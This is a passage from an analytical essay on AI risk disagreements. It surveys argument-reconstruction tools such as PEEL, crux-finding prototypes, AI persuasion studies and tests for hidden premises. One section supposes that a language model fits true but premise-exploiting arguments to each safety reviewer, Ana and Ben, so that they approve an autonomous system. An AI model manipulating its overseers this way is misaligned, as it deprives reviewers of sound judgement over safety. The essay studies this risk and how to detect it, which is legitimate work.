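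The comparison may overstate disagreement because it treats eight years of interviews as a single debate. It pairs the guests of episodes 70 and 475, for example, and those of episodes 83 and 404. A guest who said in 2018 that dangerous AI was nowhere in sight may not disagree with one who says in 2026 that it is close, since the second has seen eight more years of progress. The odds of a conclusion being pessimistic were about 47% higher after the release of ChatGPT, so some of the disagreement over forecasts could come from the dates of the interviews. Comparing only guests who appeared within about a year of each other would show how much.

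### Design or emergence

Koçak and colleagues also used the models to group arguments that rely on the same causal mechanism. For existential risk, this produced 38 optimistic mechanisms and 32 pessimistic ones. They then matched the two lists by hand and concluded that the debate has one main axis, which they call design versus emergence. It runs from seeing AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control to seeing it as a process whose abilities and failures go beyond what anyone foresaw.

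Five guests made the optimists' design argument, which is that people want to dominate others because natural selection gave them that drive, whereas engineers design AI and have no reason to include it. The most common pessimistic mechanism, used by 12 guests, is that AI systems will become far more capable than people while pursuing their own goals. Such a system will try to preserve itself and acquire resources whatever its goal, so it could be dangerous without an evolved drive to dominate.

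The axis explains why these two groups talk past each other. Someone who thinks of a drive as a component will ask who would install it, which will seem irrelevant to someone who thinks of it as a by-product. But the axis doesn't fit everyone. Four optimists argued that a truly intelligent system would weigh many goals and reason about ethics, so it would not pursue one goal at any cost. They expect good behaviour to emerge without anyone designing it. Belrose and Pope would also be hard to place, because they accept that developers do not choose what a network learns, but think that training favours harmless solutions.

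The most common pessimistic mechanism includes the claim that most possible goals leave no place for humans. This counting argument needs a premise about how likely training is to produce each goal, but the catalogue entry has no such premise. PEEL can fill a gap that makes an argument look incomplete, but this argument looks complete to anyone who already assumes the goals are about equally likely.

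Koçak and colleagues compare their findings with those of FRI's adversarial collaboration, which also traced disagreement about AI risk mainly to differing forecasts and views of how the world works, and little of it to moral conflict. The agreement is encouraging because the two projects used different people and different methods. The researchers also cite it in reply to the objection that a study of transcripts would miss conflicts over values, since guests seldom state their values. They also reply that PEEL recovers unstated values, but this is less convincing because a model asked what value would complete an argument will probably supply the conventional one.

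The two projects agree less closely on the details. Many of FRI's sceptics doubted that long theoretical arguments could justify much confidence about the future. None of PEEL's five types covers a disagreement about what counts as good evidence, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. In Andreessen's dispute with Yudkowsky, for example, one root disagreement was whether arguments about existential risk have any testable content, and PEEL recorded it as a disagreement about a fact.

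### Checking a reconstruction against the speaker

The speakers did not confirm any of these reconstructions. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they study only the reasoning people express, which may differ from what persuaded them. But a reader can compare a reconstruction with what the speaker said. For example, Yampolskiy's interview gives reason to doubt the supposed root of his disagreement with LeCun.

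PEEL's first root concerns whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. But in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy allows that developers may do a good job with the next few generations of models. When Fridman asked whether people could anticipate the dangers and defend against them, Yampolskiy replied, "We can definitely keep up for a while." He objected that nobody can keep up forever, because the gap in intelligence will eventually become too large. If so, he could accept all of LeCun's forecast of gradual progress and keep his conclusion. He expects fast progress, but his argument doesn't seem to depend on it.

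PEEL sets two premises against each other that could easily both be true. LeCun's is that superintelligence will emerge through a series of slightly smarter systems. Yampolskiy's is that systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and encounter malicious people. Agreement about gradual progress also would not settle the four divergences that PEEL derives from this disagreement. Yampolskiy would still think that no proof can guarantee the behaviour of a system that rewrites itself.

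The other two roots both contrast a statement by LeCun with Yampolskiy's premise that existential risks allow no second chance, so they are probably one disagreement recorded twice. The list of three roots may therefore contain only one real disagreement, about whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Yampolskiy's argument has another gap, because the premise that nobody can guarantee permanent safety doesn't imply that disaster is likely. Nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash, but flying is still safe enough for most people. A person could consistently accept both LeCun's conclusion that the risks are manageable and Yampolskiy's that no guarantee is possible, so the fourth step should have excluded the pair. Yampolskiy clearly does disagree with LeCun, since Fridman introduces him as someone who puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity above 99.99%. But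 he must reach that figure using a premise that is missing from the reconstruction.

PEEL supplied one implicit premise, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. Few people would dispute it. Another possible implicit premise is that any bug in a superintelligence would eventually be fatal. Fridman pressed Yampolskiy on a similar point, saying there was a big leap from a system doing something unintended to a system killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage a system can do grows with its capabilities.

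Another candidate is that the yearly risk will never fall very low. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure is r every year, then

$$P(\text{no such failure in } n \text{ years}) = (1-r)^n$$

If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37%, and over longer periods it approaches zero. If the risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth each year, as it might for a technology that engineers keep refining, the chance of getting through a century is about 90%, and it stays at about 90% over longer periods. Neither case guarantees safety, but only the first supports Yampolskiy's pessimism.

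This suggests that a better candidate for a double crux is whether the yearly chance of an unrecoverable failure will fall quickly as AI systems improve. LeCun's turbojets are an example of a falling risk, while Yampolskiy's widening gap in intelligence implies a rising one. This candidate is only a guess, and as with PEEL's, nobody has asked either of them about it. All of these premises would help complete the argument, and the transcript doesn't show which he relies on.

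PEEL leaves out the interviewer's words, so its reconstruction can present a premise from a question as part of the guest's argument. When Fridman asked Yampolskiy for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy civilisation, Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Without that exchange, Yampolskiy's hundred years without a bug sounds like his own standard for safety.

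### What people checked

The researchers trained two doctoral students in the method to check part of PEEL's work. Each student extracted arguments by hand from 30 randomly chosen summaries, then saw what PEEL had extracted from the same summaries. The researchers asked the students whether they were satisfied with PEEL's output, whether it contained anything invented, and whether it had left out anything important.

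In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of PEEL's 109 arguments. When the researchers repeated the exercise with output from June 2026, both students fully accepted 196 of 200 arguments. The students found nothing invented and only one missing conclusion.

This is good evidence that PEEL can describe the content of a summary accurately, but weaker evidence about the interviews, because the students worked from model-written summaries and could not have noticed mistakes in them. The second test also reused the summaries from the first. In addition, a student could accept an implicit premise as reasonable even if the speaker hadn't relied on it. For example, a student could have accepted any of the premises suggested above for Yampolskiy.

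The same 30 summaries produced 109 arguments in one version and 200 in the next, so the number of arguments in an interview depends heavily on how the models divide it up. One student recorded the computer scientist Andrew Ng's claim that AI would concentrate wealth and power as a separate conclusion, while PEEL made it a premise of his conclusion that worrying about the alignment of AGI is a distraction. The student thought this difference was reasonable and that two people might also differ in this way. But PEEL compares conclusions only with others on the same topic, so the choice could affect which opponents it compares Ng with.

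The main findings depend on later stages, in which the models decide which conclusions conflict, where the arguments diverge and which divergences are roots. The appendix to Koçak and colleagues contains no human accuracy test for any of these. While developing the system, the researchers read cases in which the two worker models disagreed and rewrote the instructions. They also read the 31 divergences, out of 21,524, that had come back with a label outside the five types. Otherwise, they report how often the models agreed with one another. For existential risk, the figures were:

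| Task | Measure of agreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Do the conclusions conflict? | All three models agree | 86.4% |
| Where do the arguments diverge? | Both workers find the conflict | 74.2% |
| | Both also place it in exactly the same premises | 59.9% |
| What type of divergence is it? | Workers agree, if both found it | 84.6% |
| Is it a root? | Both workers match the final decision | 72.5% |

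Each rate is fairly high on its own, but a finding about root divergences requires several of these decisions to be right. If the rates are independent, then in about 46% of cases both workers found the conflict, agreed on its type and matched the final decision about whether it was a root. Requiring them to place it in exactly the same premises lowers the figure to about 37%. In the remaining cases, the result depends partly on which worker's answer GPT-4.1 chose.

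Agreement between the three models doesn't show that they are accurate, because they learned from similar text and may make the same mistakes. The comparison of LeCun and Yampolskiy went through every stage, and the researchers chose it as their leading example.

Random labeling errors would tend to blur the differences between types of premise rather than create them, so the broad result that these speakers seldom contradict each other about current facts is probably right. A bias shared by the models could distort the results more. For instance, the models might detect conflicts between two predictions more reliably than conflicts between two descriptions of the present. The researchers' confidence intervals wouldn't reveal this, because they account for the choice of conclusions but not for errors in the models' labels.

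A direct test would take fairly little effort. The researchers could send each guest the reconstruction of their argument and ask, for each premise, whether they accept it and whether they would change their conclusion if it were false. Answers to the second question would also show which root divergences are cruxes.

### A crux that only splits the group

Talk to the City, or T3C, is a tool that uses language models to summarise what many people have said in surveys, interviews or other texts. It normally lists the most common views first. Weights & Biases' *Finding cruxes in T3C* describes a prototype that looks for disagreements instead. For each topic, a model reads the participants' claims and writes a new statement, called a crux, that would best divide them into those who would agree with it and those who would disagree.

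Double crux uses "crux" more strictly, to mean a statement that is someone's reason for their view. A statement can divide a group perfectly without being a crux in this sense. For example, one of the prototype's statements, that advanced AI will have mainly positive effects on society, separates optimists from pessimists well, but only because it restates what they disagree about.

The prototype compares the statements in pairs. A participant scores 1 if they agree with one statement and disagree with the other, 0 if they respond to both the same way, and 0.5 if either response is unknown. The pairs with the highest totals are meant to be the most controversial. Suppose two optimists and two pessimists consider the statements "the benefits of AI outweigh the risks" and "nobody can control a superintelligence". Each person accepts one and rejects the other, so the pair scores 4 out of 4.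 If the second statement becomes "people can control a superintelligence", the score drops to 0, although the four people disagree as much as before. A pair on which nobody has an opinion scores 2. The score therefore depends largely on how the model words its statements.

The only reported evaluation is a set of spot checks by the prototype's developers, who tried it on essays and manifestos about AI by up to ten authors or groups of authors. Two of the statements near the top of one list were practically duplicates. The tool also reported a surprising disagreement between Yudkowsky and Katja Grace, an AI researcher who shares many of his concerns. It had attributed to Grace the view that work on making AI more capable helps people learn to align it, but the developers found that view in her essay in a list of other people's opinions she was discussing. Weights & Biases presents this as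 a difficult case that the tool needs to handle. It is a serious problem for any attempt to extract premises, because people who argue carefully spend a lot of time describing views they reject.

### When the opponents take part

Tools that work with people as they argue can avoid some of these problems, since a participant can object to a bad reconstruction. The Double Crux Bot was a chatbot that guided two people who disagreed through a double crux conversation on Slack or Discord. Its developers built it on a version of GPT during a 2023 residency run by Epistea, and drew heavily on Tyre's pattern for facilitators.

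*Announcing the Double Crux Bot* gives the example of two colleagues who disagree about whether their organisation needs a code of conduct. One thinks a code does harm unless somebody enforces it well, while the other thinks it improves the culture either way. The double crux might be whether a code needs enforcement. The bot would stop there and leave them to work out what to do.

The bot's developers recommended it for people who are building something together and disagree about how. They thought it less useful for conflicts of interest, personal values, and "deeply technical or highly abstract topics", which include most disputes about alignment. When a reader asked for good examples, they posted conversations about tea and biking. They asked users for feedback to evaluate the bot, but the announcement reports no results, so there is no evidence on whether it found real cruxes or helped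 people resolve more disagreements. They shut down the hosted version in May 2025 and no longer maintain the bot, though the code remains public.

A more ambitious project continued as far as an experiment. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reported on a dispute between two groups of psychologists. One group had found that people shown a display of faces overestimate the percentage from an ethnic minority. Their critics pointed to results with dark and light grey discs in place of faces. If people overestimate a minority of discs in the same way, the effect may have little to do with ethnicity. In *Reply to Gayet et al* (2022), Kardosh, Sklar and Hassin defended the view that the effect is social as well as cognitive.

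By the time of the collaboration, the dispute had narrowed to whether people overestimate a minority group in the display even more if that group is also a minority where they live.

Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show the central disagreements, and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined these drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. They varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnicity of the participants' communities, because some faces might stand out more than others. By showing the same kinds of face to people from different communities, the researchers could separate that effect from the effect of living where a group is rare.

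People overestimated the share of minority faces, and did so more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After seeing the results, the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. Members of both camps are among the paper's 18 authors.

The language models' contribution is hard to judge because Mellers and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that they did not test their approach against adversarial collaboration without AI. The camps converged after they saw the data, so the experiments alone may explain the convergence. Some of the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* also reported convergence without AI, so one success with AI could have happened even if the models made no difference.

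Mellers and colleagues suggest that the models can also make it easier to start a collaboration, and that opponents may regard the process as fairer when an outside observer organises the debate. Both benefits are plausible, since two camps that have criticised each other in print may be more willing to correct a model's account of their views than to accept one written by the other side. But a model might still state one camp's position better than the other's, so the process could seem fairer than it is, although members of each camp were there to object if this happened.

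The dispute also had advantages that most arguments about alignment lack. Both camps studied the same quantity, the percentage of faces that people think they saw, and could compare it with the correct answer. They could run the decisive experiment on volunteers without waiting years for the result. FRI's participants had no comparable way to find out whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100.

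Some narrower disputes about alignment do resemble the one in psychology. For example, the studies of o3 and Olmo 3 pointed in different directions on whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. The people involved could agree in advance on which models to train, what to measure and which result would count against each explanation. A language model could draft a list of differences between the two studies and propose designs that vary one difference at a time. Testing whether this helped would require giving several such disputes to teams with a language model and several to teams without one, then comparing how often each group produced a test that both sides accepted.

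## AI arguments fitted to what a reader already assumes

A language model that can list a person's unstated premises can also use them to pick an argument the person will accept. Suppose a company wants an AI system to run its computer network without a human approving each action, and has a language model explain the safety case to its review board. Ana, a board member, assumes that a system that behaves well in tests will generally keep behaving well. Ben, another member, thinks tests show little but trusts mathematical guarantees.

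The model tells Ana that the system passed three independent safety tests. As in the earlier calculation, this raises her confidence that it is safe from 50% to 97%. The model tells Ben about a proof that a certain kind of idealised agent never gains anything by resisting shutdown. Ben takes it for granted that the proof very probably applies to the real system. If he gives that a 90% chance, would call the system safe if it does, and would stay at 50% if it doesn't, his new estimate is

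$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$$

Both now support the proposal, and every sentence they read was true. But both messages depend on unstated premises. Ana's is that an unsafe system would probably fail the tests, and Ben's is that a trained neural network resembles the agent in the proof. If an unsafe system would pass as often as a safe one, Ana should still be at 50%. If the proof has only a 10% chance of applying, Ben should be at 55%.

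Ben could have told Ana why the tests show so little, and Ana might have asked Ben whether the proof applies to this particular network. Since they now agree about the proposal, they have little reason to compare messages.

A writer can surface a hidden premise by stating it so that readers can judge it, or exploit it by leaving it unstated and relying on readers to believe it already. A model could learn to exploit premises without planning to if its training rewarded explanations that readers found convincing.

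### Lying, flattery and common ground

A rule against false statements would not have helped Ana, whose test results were already accurate, or Ben. Such a rule helps when the case for a claim depends on falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued for or against it. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories.

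A fitted argument also differs from flattery, which tells people what they want to hear, often by agreeing with them. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes an experiment in which people debated controversial topics with a language model. Their opinions hardly changed, but the model's stated position shifted substantially. In Ana's case, the model may have talked her out of opposing the proposal. A fitted argument changes the reader's conclusion without changing the premise behind it.

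Fitting an argument to a reader's assumptions is hard to distinguish from ordinary good explanation, since every argument has to start from something the reader accepts. The philosopher Chaïm Perelman held that persuasion works by appealing to premises and values the audience already regards as legitimate, according to *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026). The same paper cites a finding that conservatives and moderates support progressive economic policies more when arguments for them appeal to patriotism, family or tradition. A conservative who values family and learns that a policy helps families has not necessarily been misled.

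The model could have started with the test record and added that the record is much weaker evidence if an unsafe system would usually pass too, as some researchers expect. Nobody can state every premise, so it seems reasonable to ask a model to state only those that informed people dispute and that would change the conclusion if false.

Some tailored arguments challenge what the reader believes instead of building on it. In the experiments in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their reasons, and a model answered those reasons with counterevidence. The model's replies depended on what each person thought, but they openly questioned that person's premises.

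### How much does personalisation add?

One of the largest studies of AI persuasion, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in 2025. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. In more than 91,000 conversations, the models tried to persuade people of a position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

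Researchers tested three ways of personalising a model's arguments. The first gave the model the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it. The second trained the model on this material and on details such as age and party. The third used the same information to train a second model to choose the first model's replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the studies.

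| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the argument | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| The same method with leading commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 | 6.1 |

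In the persuasion training, the second model learned from past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. Training a model to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing to its persuasiveness.

The most persuasive models made the most factual claims. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Telling the model to use moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, persuaded people less than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

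The extra persuasion came with more errors. When that version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Persuasion training also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. For a system that combined the most persuasive settings, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate.

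The errors were probably a by-product rather than the cause. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The effect of dense information also varies by model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that instructions to use information made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

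The 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing about someone before the conversation starts. But people also reveal their views as they talk, and even a model with no advance information can respond to them. Some of the 2.94 points that a conversation adds over a fixed message may therefore come from fitting the argument to the person, and the rest from extra information or closer attention. The experiment does not separate these effects.

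### Speaking as the reader's own side

A more direct way to use a reader's assumptions is to argue like someone who shares them. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025, in the 2026 volume of *AI & Society*), Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4 write in the language of Democrats or Republicans, drawing on the party's beliefs without naming the party. The 4,955 American participants read messages for or against three claims, about vaccine mandates, rigged elections and the deportation of immigrants.

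Overall, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4's ordinary messages. The estimated differences were just over one point, favouring the party's voice when messages supported a claim and the ordinary messages when they opposed one. Some messages, however, were more persuasive in the voice of the reader's own party than in the other party's. The difference was 4.3 points for messages claiming that US elections are rigged and 3.7 points for messages against vaccine mandates.

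Readers could tell which party GPT-4 was imitating only 46% of the time, so the imitation may have been too poor to show what a good one could do. Party is also a crude guide to what someone assumes about a particular question, since two Republicans can oppose a vaccine mandate for different reasons.

### Studies that found larger effects

Two experiments from October 2026 found that personalised stories could have a much larger effect. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write about their own lives after an imagined event. In one experiment, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of a cut in funding for medical training. In the other, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. Others read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something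 unrelated.

The personalised story raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations and support for satellite security by 0.54, compared with the expert's story. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The effect on support for science funding was 0.32 among people who knew little about the subject and close to zero among the rest. The evidence that familiarity mattered was weaker in the satellite experiment.

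The experiments can't show how much of this came from personalisation, because participants who got a personal story also helped to write it, and no one helped to write an impersonal story about the same event. The results still show how a message can increase support without addressing the disputed premise. Imagining the day the satellites fail makes an attack feel close, but it provides no evidence about how likely an attack is or whether more spending would prevent it.

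Other results are mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information. The same paper cites four studies in which personalised ChatGPT messages were more influential than generic ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more in donations than generic appeals in one study but not in another, and appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worst in both. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings conflict partly because researchers personalise messages in different ways, such as by people's initial preferences or by their demographics.

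### Beliefs about AI risk

Few experiments measure whether arguments change people's views of AI risk. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and AI safety researchers. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

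| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had never heard of the subject. People with little familiarity also gained the most confidence in their estimates. Their average confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience.

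The pattern is clear except among the experts, where the fall comes from two people. The audience had chosen to attend, and its median estimate was between 40% and 60% beforehand. There was no comparison group, so some people may have raised their estimates because they felt the event called for it. In the study, a human speaker gave everyone the same argument. The results suggest that newcomers are easier to persuade, but the experts may have been unmoved only because they had already heard the argument. An argument chosen to suit their assumptions might have been new to them.

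Written warnings can also change the public's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 815 Americans about seven or eight pages to read on AI. Those who read articles about catastrophic dangers changed their views substantially. The others read neutral explanations, and wording that attributed human qualities to the systems made little difference to their views.

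The closest evidence on experts comes from human-written texts that were the same for every reader. The passages in Field's survey barely changed the views of machine-learning specialists, few of whom were safety researchers. In a 2022 pilot study, Vael Gates and Collin Burns had 28 machine-learning researchers rate introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by people in their own field and disliked philosophical ones, including a talk by Carlsmith. But they rated how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, so an article on another subject might have come first. A commenter pointed out that the top-rated piece spends little time on AI risk.

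Nobody appears to have published a test of tailored AI arguments on alignment researchers, so claims about how well such arguments would work on them are extrapolated from other people and other subjects.

### Is the danger overstated?

The small effect of personalisation in the *Science* study is the best reason to think so. The study had a very large sample, and its models could draw on people's own explanations of their views. Costello and colleagues also found that persuasion depended mainly on facts. Their model reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as much when it announced its aim, wrote half as much or sent a single message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning. If people respond mainly to evidence, a manipulative system has less to gain from studying them.

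An eight-week field experiment gives another reason for doubt. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, the assistant quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation on the subject moved other participants' views by 0.36.

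Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about economics, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the hidden instructions had no effect on those people, the average effect on the rest was 0.034 divided by 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations. That is still far below 0.36, so passing remarks seem much weaker than a sustained argument. But the model with hidden instructions had to wait for a sustained conversation about its subject, while someone who asks a model to assess a safety proposal has already started one.

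This experiment also weakens the objection that researchers have tested only old models in short exchanges. It ran for two months in the summer of 2026 and used Claude Sonnet 5 as well as an older DeepSeek model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about relationships on five consecutive days. Repeated use did more than personalisation to change how competent, useful and close the model seemed, though the study did not test persuasion. So far, tests with newer models and longer use have not revealed a large effect of tailoring that earlier tests missed.

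The objection that the participants were members of the public is stronger. Tailoring helps only if different people respond to different arguments. Suppose half of a group responds best to test results and half to proofs. The argument that suits a reader moves them by 10 points, and the other by 2. Sending everybody a single argument moves them by 6 points on average, so perfect tailoring adds 4. If the two figures were 8.9 and 8.1, a single argument would move people by 8.5 on average and tailoring would add only 0.4, close to the result in the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise interpret their result as evidence that people differ little in their responses to political messages.

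People who have studied AI risk may differ more. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups, for instance, predicted that they would react very differently to an accepted solution to alignment. Their actual reactions weren't measured, but the predictions are closer to the example with large differences than to the one with small differences.

A system would also have to identify the reader's assumptions. If it chose the wrong argument a quarter of the time in the first example, tailoring would add 2 points instead of 4. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* (2026) reports experiments in which OpenAI's o3 was worse than people at working out what to disclose to someone whose preferences were hidden, but better at persuading others about their real views. Alignment researchers' assumptions would be easier to identify than most people's, because many have published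 their reasons.

The finding that evidence persuades best is only partly reassuring. Ana's test results and Ben's proof are both evidence, and a message can contain 25 accurate facts without explaining why they bear on the conclusion. The experiments measured changes in opinion and the accuracy of claims, but not whether people could name the premise an argument depended on or would have objected to it.

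Many arguments may rely on hidden premises even if tailoring them to individual readers has little benefit. If nearly everyone on the review board assumed that good behaviour in tests carries over to real use, the model could send all of them the message it wrote for Ana. They would still leave the premise unexamined, even though tailoring the message to each of them would add nothing.

So the evidence counts against the idea that personalised AI arguments are exceptionally persuasive to the general public. It is much weaker evidence about specialists who judge safety cases, where a few mistaken approvals could matter more than a small average shift in opinion. Specialists may be better at spotting a missing premise. One of Field's respondents complained that a passage extending a trend in AI progress "assumes the underlying model doesn't have a plateau", but this respondent already distrusted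 such extrapolations. A reader who expected the trend to continue would have had less reason to notice the assumption.

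## How to tell whether an argument surfaces a crux or exploits it

A hidden premise does less harm in a field where people can eventually find the mistake through an experiment or a proof. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. In some areas they only have to check whether a number improves, such as a model's accuracy in predicting text. In physics or biology they also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or check the mathematics behind it. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debates, they can only think and argue about a claim, with no result that settles it, and disagreements tend to last.

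Carlsmith regards much alignment research as ordinary empirical science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, even if AI systems do the work. He worries more about the conceptual part, which includes describing threats that nobody can test for yet, choosing an overall strategy and writing safety cases. A safety case can draw on many experiments, but somebody still has to combine them into one judgement of the risk.

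Such work can go wrong even if the AI system has no hostile plan. Carlsmith imagines a company that asks its AI systems how to build AGI and gets a plan that appeals to the company because of its mistaken beliefs about AI. The company discovers the problem when the plan fails. But a safety case with the same fault could win approval, and the reviewers might learn of their mistake only when the system did serious harm.

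One reader objected that conceptual judgement matters in ordinary science too. The reader had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells, and found two figures, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating both experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The reader thought one team had made a false assumption about what it was measuring, probably without realising it was assuming anything.

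Carlsmith replied that he was classifying research by the tools for evaluating it, regardless of the kind of thinking needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but people could test it. Likewise, once someone suggests that the two teams measured different things, a biologist can probably design an experiment to check. The reader wasn't satisfied. When an AI system points out an idea missing from an analysis, a person can usually confirm the gap, but they have no easy way to confirm its assessment that an analysis looks fine.

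Both seem to be right. Hidden premises are common in every science, and experiments help mainly after somebody has named one. The reader's last point also limits any method for finding them, since a method can show that an argument depends on a particular premise but not that it depends on no others.

### Is the premise really a crux?

There is no standard test for whether an argument surfaces a crux or exploits it. The five checks below combine lessons from the methods and failures described so far, and researchers have tried only parts of them. Three test whether someone's conclusion depends on the premise. The other two examine how a particular text treats the premise.

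The simplest check is to write out the argument with the missing premise filled in, then ask the person who made it whether they believe the premise and whether the argument needs it. People may disown a crux because of its wording, or accept one because it sounds reasonable. A critic could measure the second problem by mixing in decoys, which are equally plausible premises that the argument doesn't seem to need. If people accept 80% of the candidate cruxes and 75% of the decoys, their acceptance is little evidence that the argument depends on those premises. Ngo, Rice and Byrnes all got reactions to the premises they proposed, but only from readers who chose to comment, and nobody seems to have used decoys.

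A person can also suppose the premise is false and say what they would then conclude, as in double crux or the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecasts. This check fails if people are bad at predicting their own reactions.

Researchers can change a language model's assumptions and observe the result. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote general beliefs into models' instructions, such as that nobody has managed to build an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound, and then asked about related details. Claude Sonnet 4 answered about 85% of the questions correctly without such a belief, but only 13% with a false one. The model may simply have been following instructions, since it was told to answer from the assigned point of view. The experiment also tests the effects of a premise the researchers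 supplied, which is easier than discovering one the model was already using.

The remaining check is whether knowing someone's view of the premise helps an outsider predict their answers to new questions, as it should if the premise is their crux. The outsider writes down predictions before asking, and somebody else predicts the same answers knowing only which camp the person belongs to. If the two do equally well, the supposed crux may be just another name for the camp.

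Carro and colleagues' experiments with people come closest to a test. Before reading any arguments, participants gave their view of a general topic, then chose between two statements about a detail of it. The researchers wrote the statements so that a false general view would lead to the false detail. For instance, someone who thinks that nobody has built a working supersonic aircraft should reject the statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. Participants' choices matched their general views about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

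So even a link that the researchers had built in predicted only two answers in three. Most of the wrong predictions were probably because the participants were not experts and many were unsure of their answers. Alignment researchers who have thought about a question for years should be more consistent. A proposed crux that predicted their answers no better than this would be a poor candidate.

### What does the text do with the premise?

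One test is to give the text to people who accept the premise and people who reject it, and ask both groups what the argument depends on. If the text surfaces the premise, both groups should be able to name it. If the text exploits it, people who accept the premise will probably agree without mentioning it, while the others object or say something is missing.

If an argument persuades some readers and not others, that proves little by itself, because even an argument that states all its premises will convince only people who accept them. Readers therefore also have to say what the argument depends on. This check is useless if all the available readers share the premise, which can easily happen in a small field. In several experiments, researchers showed the same material to people with different beliefs, but they measured opinions or accuracy and did not ask anyone to name a premise.

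The other way is to repeat the argument with its premise stated. One group of readers gets the original, and a second gets the same text with an added sentence such as "this assumes that an unsafe system would probably have failed these tests". Any caveat might make readers more cautious, so a third group should get the original with an added assumption nobody disputes. Suppose 70% of readers accept the original, 66% accept it with the undisputed assumption, and 45% accept it with the disputed one. Caution then explains about 4 points of the 25-point drop, and the other 21 come from readers noticing a premise they doubt.

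This check can miss a problem too. A writer who states an assumption confidently may seem candid and be more persuasive as a result. People who firmly believe the assumption will accept the argument whether or not it is stated, so the check works best on readers who have never thought about the assumption.

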